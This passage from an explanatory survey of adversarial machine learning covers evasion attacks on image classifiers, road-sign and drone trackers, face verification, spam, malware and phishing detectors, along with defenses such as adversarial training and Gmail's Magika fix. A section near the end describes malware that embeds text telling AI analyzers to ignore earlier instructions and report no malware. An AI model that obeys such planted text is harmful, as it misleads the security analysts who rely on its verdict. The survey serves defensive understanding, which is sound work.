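Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which agrees with the published attacks in the survey of practitioners described earlier. An attacker can easily send that many if nobody is monitoring the queries, but they would stand out on a service that usually receives only a few from each customer.

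Transfer attacks can work without querying the target. The attacker trains a surrogate model, attacks it with full knowledge of its gradients, and submits the result to the real system. An attacker with query access can also use the target's answers to train a better surrogate. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features that separately trained networks share. In their tests, transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the "mislabeled" images.

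Much of the research on transfer gives the attacker an unrealistically good surrogate, trained on the same data as the target. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, removed this advantage. For three two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they collected one set of images from Bing and another from Google. They trained 72 models, using three network designs and four levels of balance between the classes, and ran almost 13,000 tests in which each model could be the surrogate or the victim.

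Attacks were much less effective when the surrogate and the victim had different designs, and some almost stopped working. Differences in the data or the class balance also made them less effective. The most successful method overall was designed specifically for transfer. Crude alterations that used no model, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black box, beat the mathematical attacks in roughly a quarter of the comparisons. The test allowed changes large enough to degrade the image visibly, and invisible changes would presumably have transferred less well.

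### Three defenses and their limits

Adversarial training makes attacks part of the learning process. Mądry and colleagues express it as a contest between two optimizations:

minimize over θ the average of [maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

For each batch of training images, the developer runs projected gradient descent against the current model, then updates the parameters so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. With a seven-step attack, each update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one. The model also has to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained this way could assign every image to the same class, even though it easily learned to classify unaltered images under ordinary training.

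In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2 to 87.3 percent. It protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a model that resists small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few. Even if every attack tried so far on a particular image has failed, adversarial training does not guarantee that another attack will fail too.

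Randomized smoothing does provide a proof. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Vassilev and colleagues credit the method to Lecuyer and colleagues, with later improvements by Cohen and colleagues. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, where p is more than half. No change with an L2 size below the certified radius R can then alter the answer:

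R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The formula comes from the worst case. Shifting the input by a distance d shifts all its noisy copies by d, and among the classifiers consistent with the votes, the winner's share falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. In that case the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

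With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. This is smaller than it may sound for pixels that run from 0 to 1, because L2 distance adds up over the whole image. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual L∞ budget, moves the image an L2 distance of 1.74. To certify the image against that attack with the same noise, the defender would need the winning class to take about 99.98 percent of the votes. More noise would increase the radius for a given share of the votes but make images harder to recognize. The defender also has to estimate p from a sample, so each certified prediction requires many runs of the model and has a small chance of error.

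Formal verification calculates what a model could output for every input within the budget. This is easy for the linear classifier with 1,000 features, because no change of up to 0.01 per feature can move the score by more than 1.0. An input with a score of 1.2 is therefore safe, but one with a score of 0.8 is not. Deep networks are much harder because each unit may be on or off, and the number of combinations can double with every unit whose state is uncertain. Some verifiers search the combinations exactly, which restricts them to small networks. Others calculate a range certain to contain every possible output. These are faster, but they may fail to certify a safe input if the range is too wide. Vassilev and colleagues list computing cost, poor scaling and the limited set of operations that verifiers support as the main obstacles.

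Both kinds of proof hold only for the budget and the measure of distance that the defender chose. For example, a certificate against tiny changes in brightness does not cover a sticker on a road sign.

### How adaptive attacks broke published defenses

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after learning exactly how a defense works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2018 study described earlier, used such attacks to break six of the nine defenses completely and a seventh partly.

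One of the seven defenses replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A jump from zero to one has no useful slope, so standard attacks stalled. The researchers ran the real model to get its output but used a smooth approximation of the jump to calculate gradients. Combined with adversarial training, the defense had appeared to keep 80 percent accuracy under attack. Under the new attack it kept 30 percent, which was worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

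Another defense resized and padded each image at random. Its inventors had said that an attack accounting for every random choice was computationally impossible. The researchers instead averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices, a technique that also helps attackers make physical objects that fool a camera from different angles. Their attack reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

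The paper also describes ways to check a defense's reported success. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it. Allowing larger changes to the input should raise the attack's success rate, and an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. If random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, the gradients are misleading. When a defense fails one of these checks, the test was probably too weak.

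Researchers were slow to learn this lesson. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 more defenses with attacks tailored to each one. Vassilev and colleagues cite this result in urging developers to test against adaptive attacks. Methods that try to detect and reject adversarial examples have fared no better, and Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them.

Adversarial training held up in the 2018 tests. The researchers could not push the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues below the accuracy its makers had reported, and their own figure was 47 percent. Robustness has improved since then, but it is still far from ordinary accuracy. Crawford and colleagues tested two networks of the same design in 2026, using a 100-step attack on CIFAR-10:

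| Largest change to each color value | Accuracy after standard training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

The 61.6 percent is not directly comparable with the 45.8 percent from 2017, because Crawford and colleagues made the attacker aim for a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake at all. Their figure is also an upper limit, because a stronger attack could lower it.

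Even if the score is accurate, it overstates the protection against an attacker who can choose what to submit. It is an average over test images, and the network misclassified 38.4 percent of them under attack. If its failures on different images were independent, an attacker with three images would have about a 77 percent chance of fooling it with at least one.

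## Evasion with physical objects, faces and road signs

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only the sticker and cannot edit the camera's image directly. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulties this creates. As a car approaches, the sign's size and angle change from frame to frame, and the light may change too. The attacker cannot alter the background, which attacks on stored images usually do. Printers reproduce colors imperfectly. A camera may not register a change of a few brightness steps, so physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones, as *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes.

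In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues showed that printed adversarial images could still fool a classifier when photographed almost head-on with a phone. However, other researchers found that slight changes in viewpoint often destroyed the effect.

### Optimizing over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved much of this problem with a method called expectation over transformation. An ordinary gradient attack looks for a change that works on one picture. Their method looks for a change that works on average over many simulated views of the same object:

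maximize over x′ the value of E[log P(y\* | t(x′))] − λ × E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn from T

Here x is the original object's surface pattern, x′ is the altered one, and y\* is the wrong class the attacker wants. T is a range of viewing conditions, and t is one view drawn from it, such as the object turned 20 degrees in dim light. E is the average over those views. The first term rewards a high probability for the wrong class, and the second penalizes the difference d between the altered and original objects as the camera would see them. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

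Suppose one change raises the log-probability of the wrong class by 3 from straight ahead but lowers it by 2 from each side, for an average of −1/3 over the three views. Another change raises it by 1 from every view. An attacker using a single frontal photograph would choose the first change, while one using expectation over transformation would choose the second because its average is higher.

The computer repeatedly draws a batch of random views, renders the object in each, computes the gradient for every rendering and adjusts the pattern along the average gradient. This works for solid objects because, once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel of a simple rendering is a weighted sum of pixels in the surface pattern plus a constant, so the gradient can pass back through the rendering to the pattern. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and the color errors of their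 3D printer.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle and baseball designed so that a standard image classifier would label them "rifle" and "espresso". In 100 photographs of each object from many angles, the classifier labeled the turtle "rifle" 82 times and the baseball "espresso" 59 times. It labeled the turtle correctly only twice and the baseball ten times. The attackers had full access to the classifier. Making the attack work across a wider range of views generally required a more visible change to the object.

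### Eyeglass frames and stop signs

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition systems with patterns printed on eyeglass frames. The wearer's pose, the lighting and the distance to the camera varied little, which made the task easier than attacking a road sign. They also devised a way to keep a pattern's colors within a printer's range, which Eykholt and colleagues later reused. For each color in the pattern, the computer multiplies together that color's distances from all the printable colors, then adds up the results. A printable color contributes zero, because one of its distances is zero, so minimizing the total pushes the pattern toward colors that will print correctly.

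Eykholt and colleagues combined this score with real photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles, as well as simulated variations. They limited the changes to patches that looked like graffiti or abstract art. When they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, their classifier classified it as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 stationary positions, from 5 to 40 feet away. In video from a car driving at up to 20 miles per hour, it made the same mistake in 84.8 percent of the sampled frames.

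These figures became famous, but the setup made the attack easier. The attackers had built the classifier and knew all its parameters. They also cropped each image by hand to show only the sign. With roughly random crops, the stickers caused the intended misclassification 70 percent of the time on average.

A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole scene before reading it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not work on standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues then extended their method to one widely used detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts this exchange and proposes putting a translucent, dotted sticker on the camera lens instead of altering the sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial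 car's sign recognition. This attack counts as demonstrated in MITRE's sense, but the paper did not establish how many other cars it would fool.

### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested physical attacks on traffic sign recognition in four borrowed or rented cars at a rooftop parking structure. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, appeared at NDSS 2025, a computer security conference. The cars were 2023 or 2024 models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limits, including one that could do both.

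The researchers chose the three published attacks that had made signs undetectable to models other than the one the attacker used, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. None of the attacks had public code, so the researchers rebuilt all three. On the original research models, two of the rebuilt attacks matched or exceeded their published success rates, and the third fell 3 points short. The researchers prepared each attack on two surrogate detectors, then drove each car past the altered signs at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons. They ran each of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign three times.

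All the cars recognized the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations tested, two succeeded in all three runs and 28 failed in all three, an overall success rate of 6.67 percent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent against unfamiliar models. Both successes were against the same car's stop sign recognition, and one used the sticker method, which had transferred only 18.9 percent of the time in earlier tests. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8 percent, failed on every car.

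Three runs are too few to rule out that an attack works on a particular car. An attack that succeeds 60 percent of the time would fail all three runs in about 6 percent of tests. But 84 failures across 28 combinations make it very unlikely that these attacks work on most cars.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason in how the cars remember signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might register it. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. If the approach contains m such moments, and the attack's chance of success at each is f₁, f₂ and so on, then

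chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With five moments and a 50 percent chance at each, hiding succeeds about 3 percent of the time and showing a false sign about 97 percent. Averaging over video frames would give 50 percent for both. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of the three hiding attacks on research models that the attacker knew fully:

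| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car that remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers of Eykholt and colleagues (RP₂) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Sign memory cannot explain all the failed attacks, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack. The car fooled by two attacks did have sign memory. The attacks probably also transferred poorly from the surrogates to the cars' own models. The slow driving speed made the attacks harder too. If a car needs one second to register a sign, it has about 13 chances over the last 30 meters at 5 miles per hour, but only about two at 30 miles per hour. An attack with a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each second would succeed about 25 percent of the time at the lower speed and 81 percent at the higher one. The 6.67 percent may therefore be too low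 for ordinary roads.

Later work supports the prediction that false signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator, guided by a detector's loss, to draw pictures that the detector identifies as signs. When they used this method to remove features from stop signs, they found that people relied most on the word "STOP". Without it, people identified a stop sign in only 19 percent of their judgments, but detectors still did so 82 percent of the time.

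The researchers tested the pictures on cars from two major brands, whose models they could not inspect. In ten drives for each setup, the cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign 97 percent of the time overall. This is much stronger evidence than a result on a research model, but the measured effect was a symbol on a screen. The unnecessary emergency stops the researchers also reported happened in a simulator. The disguise was also imperfect, since only 41 percent of participants thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life.

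### Drones and surveillance cameras

A drone that follows a person usually estimates distance from the size of the box its software draws around them. If the box shrinks, the drone moves closer until the box returns to its original size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploited this with a patterned umbrella that makes the tracking model draw too small a box. If the pattern halves the box's height, a drone following at 10 meters moves in to about 5 meters. The pattern must keep working as the umbrella fills more of the picture, so the researchers optimized it for a sequence of shrinking distances.

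The attack always brought a drone the researchers had built, using a model they knew, close enough to capture, crash or disrupt by other means. The researchers also captured or crashed three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, without access to their models. A person with an umbrella could use the same technique to avoid the police or to defend themselves against a stalker.

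*Banshee* (2026) describes an attack that uses sound, rather than a pattern, to make a drone's tracking software lose its target or follow something else. The sound disturbs the gimbal, the stabilizing mount that holds the drone's camera, which causes the tracking model to misidentify its target. In physical tests, which included flights by a closed-source commercial drone, the average success rate was 79.1 percent for switching targets and 95.5 percent for disabling tracking.

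Clothing adds another difficulty for the attacker because fabric folds and stretches. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes how designers add simulated bending to expectation over transformation and repeat a pattern across the cloth so that some of it faces the camera from any side. The paper's clothes defeated several defenses developed against smaller printed patches. In *AdvTiles* (2026), adversarial camouflage clothing hid people from a detector more than 90 percent of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

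Those rates apply to detectors, which are only one part of a surveillance system. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) points out that a system may also follow people from frame to frame and combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones. If errors in different frames were independent, someone hidden in 90 percent of frames would still have a 65 percent chance of being detected at least once in ten frames. Real errors tend to cluster, so the chance could be much lower, but it can't be calculated from a per-frame rate alone. A pattern that works in visible light may also have no effect on a thermal camera. Researchers have built garments that target both, including some that the wearer can switch on by heating them.

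### Attacks on face checks

Researchers carried out all these tests on cars, drones and detectors, but criminals have been attacking face verification for years because getting past it can give them access to money. In a typical remote check, the user photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. The software checks whether the document is genuine and whether a live person is in front of the camera, then compares the selfie with the photograph on the document. It may also search earlier selfies for the same face under other names.

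The US company ID.me runs such checks for government agencies. In the second half of 2020, it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks at state unemployment agencies, according to NIST (2025). People wore masks, used deepfakes (synthetic images or videos of a person), or presented pictures and videos of other people. The figure combines these very different methods and counts only attempts that the company noticed, so it doesn't show how many succeeded or went unnoticed.

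A New Jersey man repeatedly fooled a facial-recognition company's identity checks. Prosecutors said he wore a large, curly orange wig to verify fake driver's licenses from several states, according to The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K*. NIST describes a $2.5 million scheme, but according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam*, that was the total he had sought through 78 claims by the time he was indicted, and he had received $900,000 of it.

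A court sentenced him in 2023. *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California, gives higher final figures for the California fraud, with at least 180 claims seeking over $7.5 million and actual losses of at least $3.4 million. The sentence also covered a separate loan fraud. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification* shows that MITRE ATLAS lists the case as an incident, so it counts as a real attack on a face verification system.

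Deepfakes can spare an attacker the difficulties of printing and lighting. Someone who feeds a synthetic video straight into the verification app, as the fraudsters in the Chinese tax case did in 2018, bypasses the camera and controls every pixel. No official count of such attempts appears to exist for 2025 or 2026. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security is extending its tests of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-generated documents. Those tests can measure which products catch fakes, but not how often criminals send them. Comparable counts would also need common definitions. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reports that the identity company Persona and University at Buffalo researchers have proposed a shared vocabulary for selfie fraud.

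### Whether a mask or wig is an adversarial example

NIST discusses the masks, deepfakes and wigs under "adversarial evasion attacks". They fit that category because someone deliberately changed what the system received to get a false identity accepted. The definition of evasion doesn't require gradients or any other mathematics, and requiring them would exclude most of the attacks that criminals actually carry out.

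Ma and colleagues take the opposing, narrower view that an adversarial attack depends on a difference between human and machine perception. On that view, a mask good enough to fool a human clerk is a disguise, because the software has only made the same mistake a person would.

Whether the wig case involved an adversarial example depends on which part of the system failed. According to Frank on Fraud, a blog about financial crime, the man wore wigs in both his selfies and the photographs on his fake licenses. The selfie and the license therefore showed the same man, and software that matched them was correct. The error was accepting the license. ID.me's chief executive also described a search for repeated faces in 2022, in Engadget's *ID.me says it uses more powerful facial recognition than previously claimed*. If a wig made that software treat one man as several people, while a person looking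 at the selfies could see that they matched, this would be an adversarial example even by the narrower definition.

It is more useful to call all these cases evasion and keep "adversarial example" for inputs that a person would judge correctly, because the two kinds need different remedies. Training a face matcher to resist small changes in pixels would not have exposed the fake licenses, because the matcher was already giving the right answer. Checking the licenses against the issuing states' records might have exposed them. ID.me's investigators eventually identified the man as a suspect and referred him to federal law enforcement.

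## Evasion of malware, phishing and spam filters

Spammers were changing their messages to fool filters years before researchers fooled image classifiers with stickers on stop signs. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how early filters worked well until spammers began adding harmless words to their emails and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. Filter makers adjusted their products to catch these tricks, and spammers moved on to new ones. This kind of evasion counts as "realized" on MITRE's scale because spammers used it for profit against working filters.

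### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues analyzed the contest as a game in which the filter and the spammer each have costs and rewards. Their filter uses naive Bayes, a simple method that counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then adds up the evidence:

score = ln[P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln[P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

Here xᵢ records whether word i is in the message. A word that is four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to the score, and one that is four times as common in legitimate mail subtracts the same amount. The filter blocks a message if its score is above a threshold, which is higher when blocking legitimate mail by mistake would do more harm.

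The spammer looks for the set of changes that brings the score below the threshold while reducing the spammer's payoff the least. If the score is 5 points too high, adding four of the innocent words is enough. In the tests, a delivered spam message added 20 units to the payoff and each added word subtracted one, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss.

The researchers used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many of the spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as letting a spam message through.

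| Spammer's method | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by a filter that anticipates the changes |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – |
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words with up to 200 characters in total | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The second filter works out which original messages a spammer would have turned into the message x′ that it has received, and adds up their probabilities:

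P(x′ | spam, after changes) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

The method depends on the spammer behaving as expected. It assumes that no spammer would send an obvious spam message if adding a few words could disguise it. The filter therefore assigns such a message zero probability of being spam and lets it through. For the same reason, it correctly let through two legitimate messages that the ordinary filter had blocked.

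When the spammers and the filter kept adapting to each other, the filter's performance never settled. In the test with added words, its performance alternated between two levels. When spammers used an innocent word heavily, the filter learned to treat it as a sign of spam. Spammers then dropped the word, and the filter began to treat it as innocent again.

The spammer in this game knows everything about the filter, and the filter's training data is clean (tampering with it would be poisoning). A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge. It gave efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear filter to attack it, and showed that they worked on real spam data. The calculated attacks in both papers are feasible in MITRE's sense, although spammers were already routinely using the cruder trick that inspired them.

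### The Cylance bypass

Adding harmless material also worked against Cylance's commercial antivirus software, which used machine learning to score programs. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found that the software was unusually likely to rate a particular video game as safe. They copied text strings from the game's files and appended them to malware, and the software then rated many of the malicious programs as safe. The malware never used the added text, so it ran as before.

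NIST calls this a universal evasion attack, meaning that one alteration works on many different inputs, so the attacker doesn't need a new one each time. Finding the game's strings took skilled work on the product, but anyone who knew them could then have reused them with almost no effort. BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, disputed the word "universal" and said the technique bypassed one component of the product in certain circumstances.

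The bypass counts as demonstrated because it worked on a product that companies were using, but NIST found no resulting attacks in the wild. NIST also found none resulting from the Proofpoint attack described earlier, or from tests in which Palo Alto Networks evaded detectors for the network traffic and web addresses that malware uses to reach its operators.

### How Gmail sorts attachments

Running every advanced malware scanner on every email attachment would be too slow and expensive for a service the size of Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes how Gmail divides the work. A fast scanner first looks for the signatures of known malware. If it finds none, one or more classifiers identify the file type and send the file to a scanner that specializes in that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs.

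One of these classifiers is Magika, a neural network that Google developed and released to the public. It reads only 1,536 bytes of each file (the first, middle and last 512) and gives a probability for each of 113 file types. Google said it sent 11 percent more files to specialized document scanners than the earlier rule-based system did.

An attacker can get around the strongest scanners by fooling only the classifier that sorts files for them, which is much easier than fooling a specialized malware scanner. A scanner built for Windows programs is poorly suited to finding malicious code in a PDF, so a PDF sent to it may pass.

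Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail was using the same ones. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, checked this by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behavior with the public version's. Anyone could therefore have prepared a white-box attack without sending Gmail any test messages. Outsiders normally have to attack such a classifier without seeing inside it, and the survey of practitioners described earlier suggests that white-box access is rare.

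### Thirteen bytes and one delivered PDF

A byte can take only 256 values, so an attacker can't move it a tiny distance along a gradient as they could a pixel's brightness. The researchers adapted greedy coordinate gradient, a method two of them had helped design for attacking language models. It uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect Magika's answer, then tries different values for them. It keeps the change that pushes the model furthest toward a wrong file type, then repeats.

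The researchers first ignored whether the altered files would still open. Changing fewer than three bytes was then enough to make Magika misidentify more than half of the files. In a more realistic test on seven common formats, including PDFs, Word documents and ZIP archives, they changed only bytes that did not affect how the file worked, such as comments in PDFs and file names in ZIP archives. Magika misidentified 90 percent of these files with 13 changed bytes, and all of them with more changes.

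These success rates count mistakes by Magika and don't measure how often malware gets through Gmail. The evidence about the whole pipeline comes from a single malicious PDF, which the researchers chose because popular antivirus scanners did not recognize it. They had to remove the ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. They altered the file further to fool older file-type tools, and Gmail then delivered it to a second account they controlled.

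The recipient also has to be able to open a file with no extension. The test PDF opened correctly on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, which identifies files by their contents. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension.

The attack on Magika counts as demonstrated because it worked on the parameters Gmail was using. The attack on the complete pipeline was also demonstrated, but only once and under favorable conditions. Neither attack counts as realized, because the researchers had Gmail's permission and sent malware only to themselves.

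### What the repair changed

Google's simplest option was to retrain Magika and keep the new parameters secret. An attacker who used one surrogate model to work out which 10 bytes to change then succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent when attacking the real model directly. But attackers could make up most of the difference by training many surrogates and looking for changes that fooled them all. Secretly changing which bytes the model read had the same weakness.

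Adversarial training to resist 10 changed bytes lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 percent, and training to resist 15 lowered it to below 90 percent. Even the smaller drop would mean many more errors for a service that handles a large number of files.

The researchers chose a defense based on AES, a standard encryption method. Before a file reaches the model, the system splits the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with a secret key. Full AES encryption would hide the patterns the model needs, so the system applies only one round. The model learns to classify the scrambled data. An attacker without the key can't easily predict how changing a byte will alter the model's input.

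An attacker who trained 512 surrogate models with different keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded against this defense about 20 percent of the time. Google put the defense into Gmail, where it adds less than a microsecond per file.

Part of the fall from 90 to 20 percent comes from no longer publishing the model that Gmail uses, rather than from the scrambling itself. The 90 percent figure is for an attacker who has the real parameters, and the 20 percent figure is for one who has to rely on surrogates. An attacker who obtained the key and parameters could still succeed, and so could one able to send enough test files.

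The number of changed bytes is also a weak measure of the attacker's effort. A person may notice heavy changes to a photograph but is unlikely to see changes to the comments hidden inside a PDF. The researchers found that most common formats leave room for more than 1,000 altered bytes near the start of the file, so having to change 50 adds little difficulty. The low success rate is better evidence that the defense works, at least against attacks prepared on surrogates.

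### Phishing pages that confuse a detector

A phishing page imitates a bank, shop or email service to steal passwords. Some detectors compare a page's appearance with the genuine pages of well-known brands. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system at a large security company. The system blocks pages that strongly resemble a brand's page but are not genuine, and lets through pages with a weak resemblance as unrelated sites. Human analysts review the pages in between, because blocking them automatically would cause too many false alarms.

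This gives a phisher a reason to make a page slightly different from the real site, similar enough to fool a person but not similar enough for the detector to classify it with high confidence.

Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages that had evaded a commercial detector and published screenshots of 100 of them. According to NIST's summary, these came from 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The 100 matches the published collection, but the 4,600 is harder to confirm. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which Apruzzese coauthored, cites the same research for more than 9,000 phishing pages missed in one month. The two totals may count different things, so dividing 100 by 4,600 doesn't give a reliable rate of deliberate evasion.

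NIST's short list of methods also leaves out a common one, changing the style of the company's name. According to the appendix of *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, 25 of the 100 pages did this, 20 used cropping and only 3 used masking. Yuan and colleagues also mention blurry logos and added background patterns. Anyone who can edit a web page can use these methods.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure which changes the attackers made on purpose. A blurry logo may be an attempt to confuse the detector or just a bad copy. Draganovic and colleagues found that most of the evasive pages they received from the security company were poorly made, which fits either explanation. The evasion of phishing detectors counts as realized, because criminals put these pages online and the detector failed to block them. But the evidence that the criminals were deliberately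 attacking a machine learning model is weaker than the label "adversarial" suggests.

*A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* reports a research attack that completely bypassed the image classifier deployed in Google Chrome's phishing detector. The pages used in the attack still looked convincing.

### Whether the pages still fool people

A phishing page that gets past a detector must still deceive a person. Yuan and colleagues tested whether such pages do so with 470 people in the United States. Half of them judged a mix of genuine pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw genuine pages, real phishing pages from the collection of 100, and pages that the researchers had altered to evade a detector they had built.

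| Type of phishing page | Share of judgments that identified it as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered | 51% |
| Real page that evaded the commercial detector | 63% |
| Altered in the laboratory: new background image | 50% |
| Altered in the laboratory: small images at the bottom | 53% |
| Altered in the laboratory: password visible as typed | 56% |
| Altered in the laboratory: spelling mistakes | 85% |

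Three of the four laboratory alterations made no statistically significant difference to people's judgments. Even replacing the whole background rarely aroused suspicion. Only 4 percent of the analyzed comments on those pages mentioned it, while 74 percent of the comments on the misspelled pages mentioned the mistakes.

People spotted the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages, but were still fooled 37 percent of the time. Evasion may not be the reason for the difference, because the evasive pages imitated only eight of the 15 brands in the study and there were no unaltered versions of the same pages for comparison.

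A phisher could rationally make a page much less convincing if that gets it past the detector. The researchers' detector caught 98 percent of ordinary phishing pages, and people accepted about 49 percent of such pages as genuine, so an ordinary page would get past both the detector and the user about 1 percent of the time (0.02 × 0.49). A misspelled page that the detector misses would fool people 15 percent of the time. Yuan and colleagues are still right that researchers should test their attacks on users.

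The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so real users would probably do worse. Draganovic and colleagues avoided this problem by telling their 126 participants, most of them from Austria and Germany, that the survey was about how people perceive websites. Participants saw 18 phishing pages that had evaded the security company's detector, along with two genuine pages. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that a phishing page belonged to a popular brand averaged about 4, and about 4.5 for the first five phishing pages.

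Participants in the European study who knew a brand were easier to deceive, and American participants in the other study did worse on brands whose sites they visited more often. Yuan and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes people overconfident.

Both studies used screenshots without web addresses, and nobody had to enter a password. The results show that many people mistake evasive pages for genuine ones, but they don't measure how many would become victims.

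### Malware that addresses AI analyzers

Security analysts now use language models to explain suspicious code, which gives malware authors a new way to attempt evasion. The malware can include a plain-English message addressed to the model, which is a form of indirect prompt injection.

In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing a message that instructed any AI model analyzing it to ignore earlier instructions and report no malware. Check Point tried the sample on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and the message failed on both. The malware appeared to be an unfinished prototype. Later that year, another security company, Koi Security, found a malicious npm package containing a note to readers that the code was legitimate.

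The npm case is a real-world use of the technique, because an attacker put it into malware that the public could download. The earlier sample is weaker evidence of real-world use, because nobody linked it to an attack on a victim. Neither case showed that the message had fooled a security product.

An attacker can write such a message without knowing anything about the model or searching for the right bytes. But the message can reveal the malware, because ordinary software has little reason to contain text assuring an AI scanner that it is harmless. Defenders can search for such phrases without using a language model, and attackers will then have to reword or hide them, much as spammers had to keep changing their innocent words.

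## Poisoning: corrupting what a model learns

The spammer who raised the weight of "meeting" in the toy filter was poisoning its training data. Poisoning also covers tampering with a model's parameters or its training process. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers use the word inconsistently. Some use it only for attacks in which the attacker supplies bad data and the victim does the training, which Fendley and colleagues call data poisoning. Others include model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a corrupted model. Data poisoning needs less access, and all three attacks on working systems that Vassilev and colleagues describe used it.

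### Ruining a model or changing a few answers

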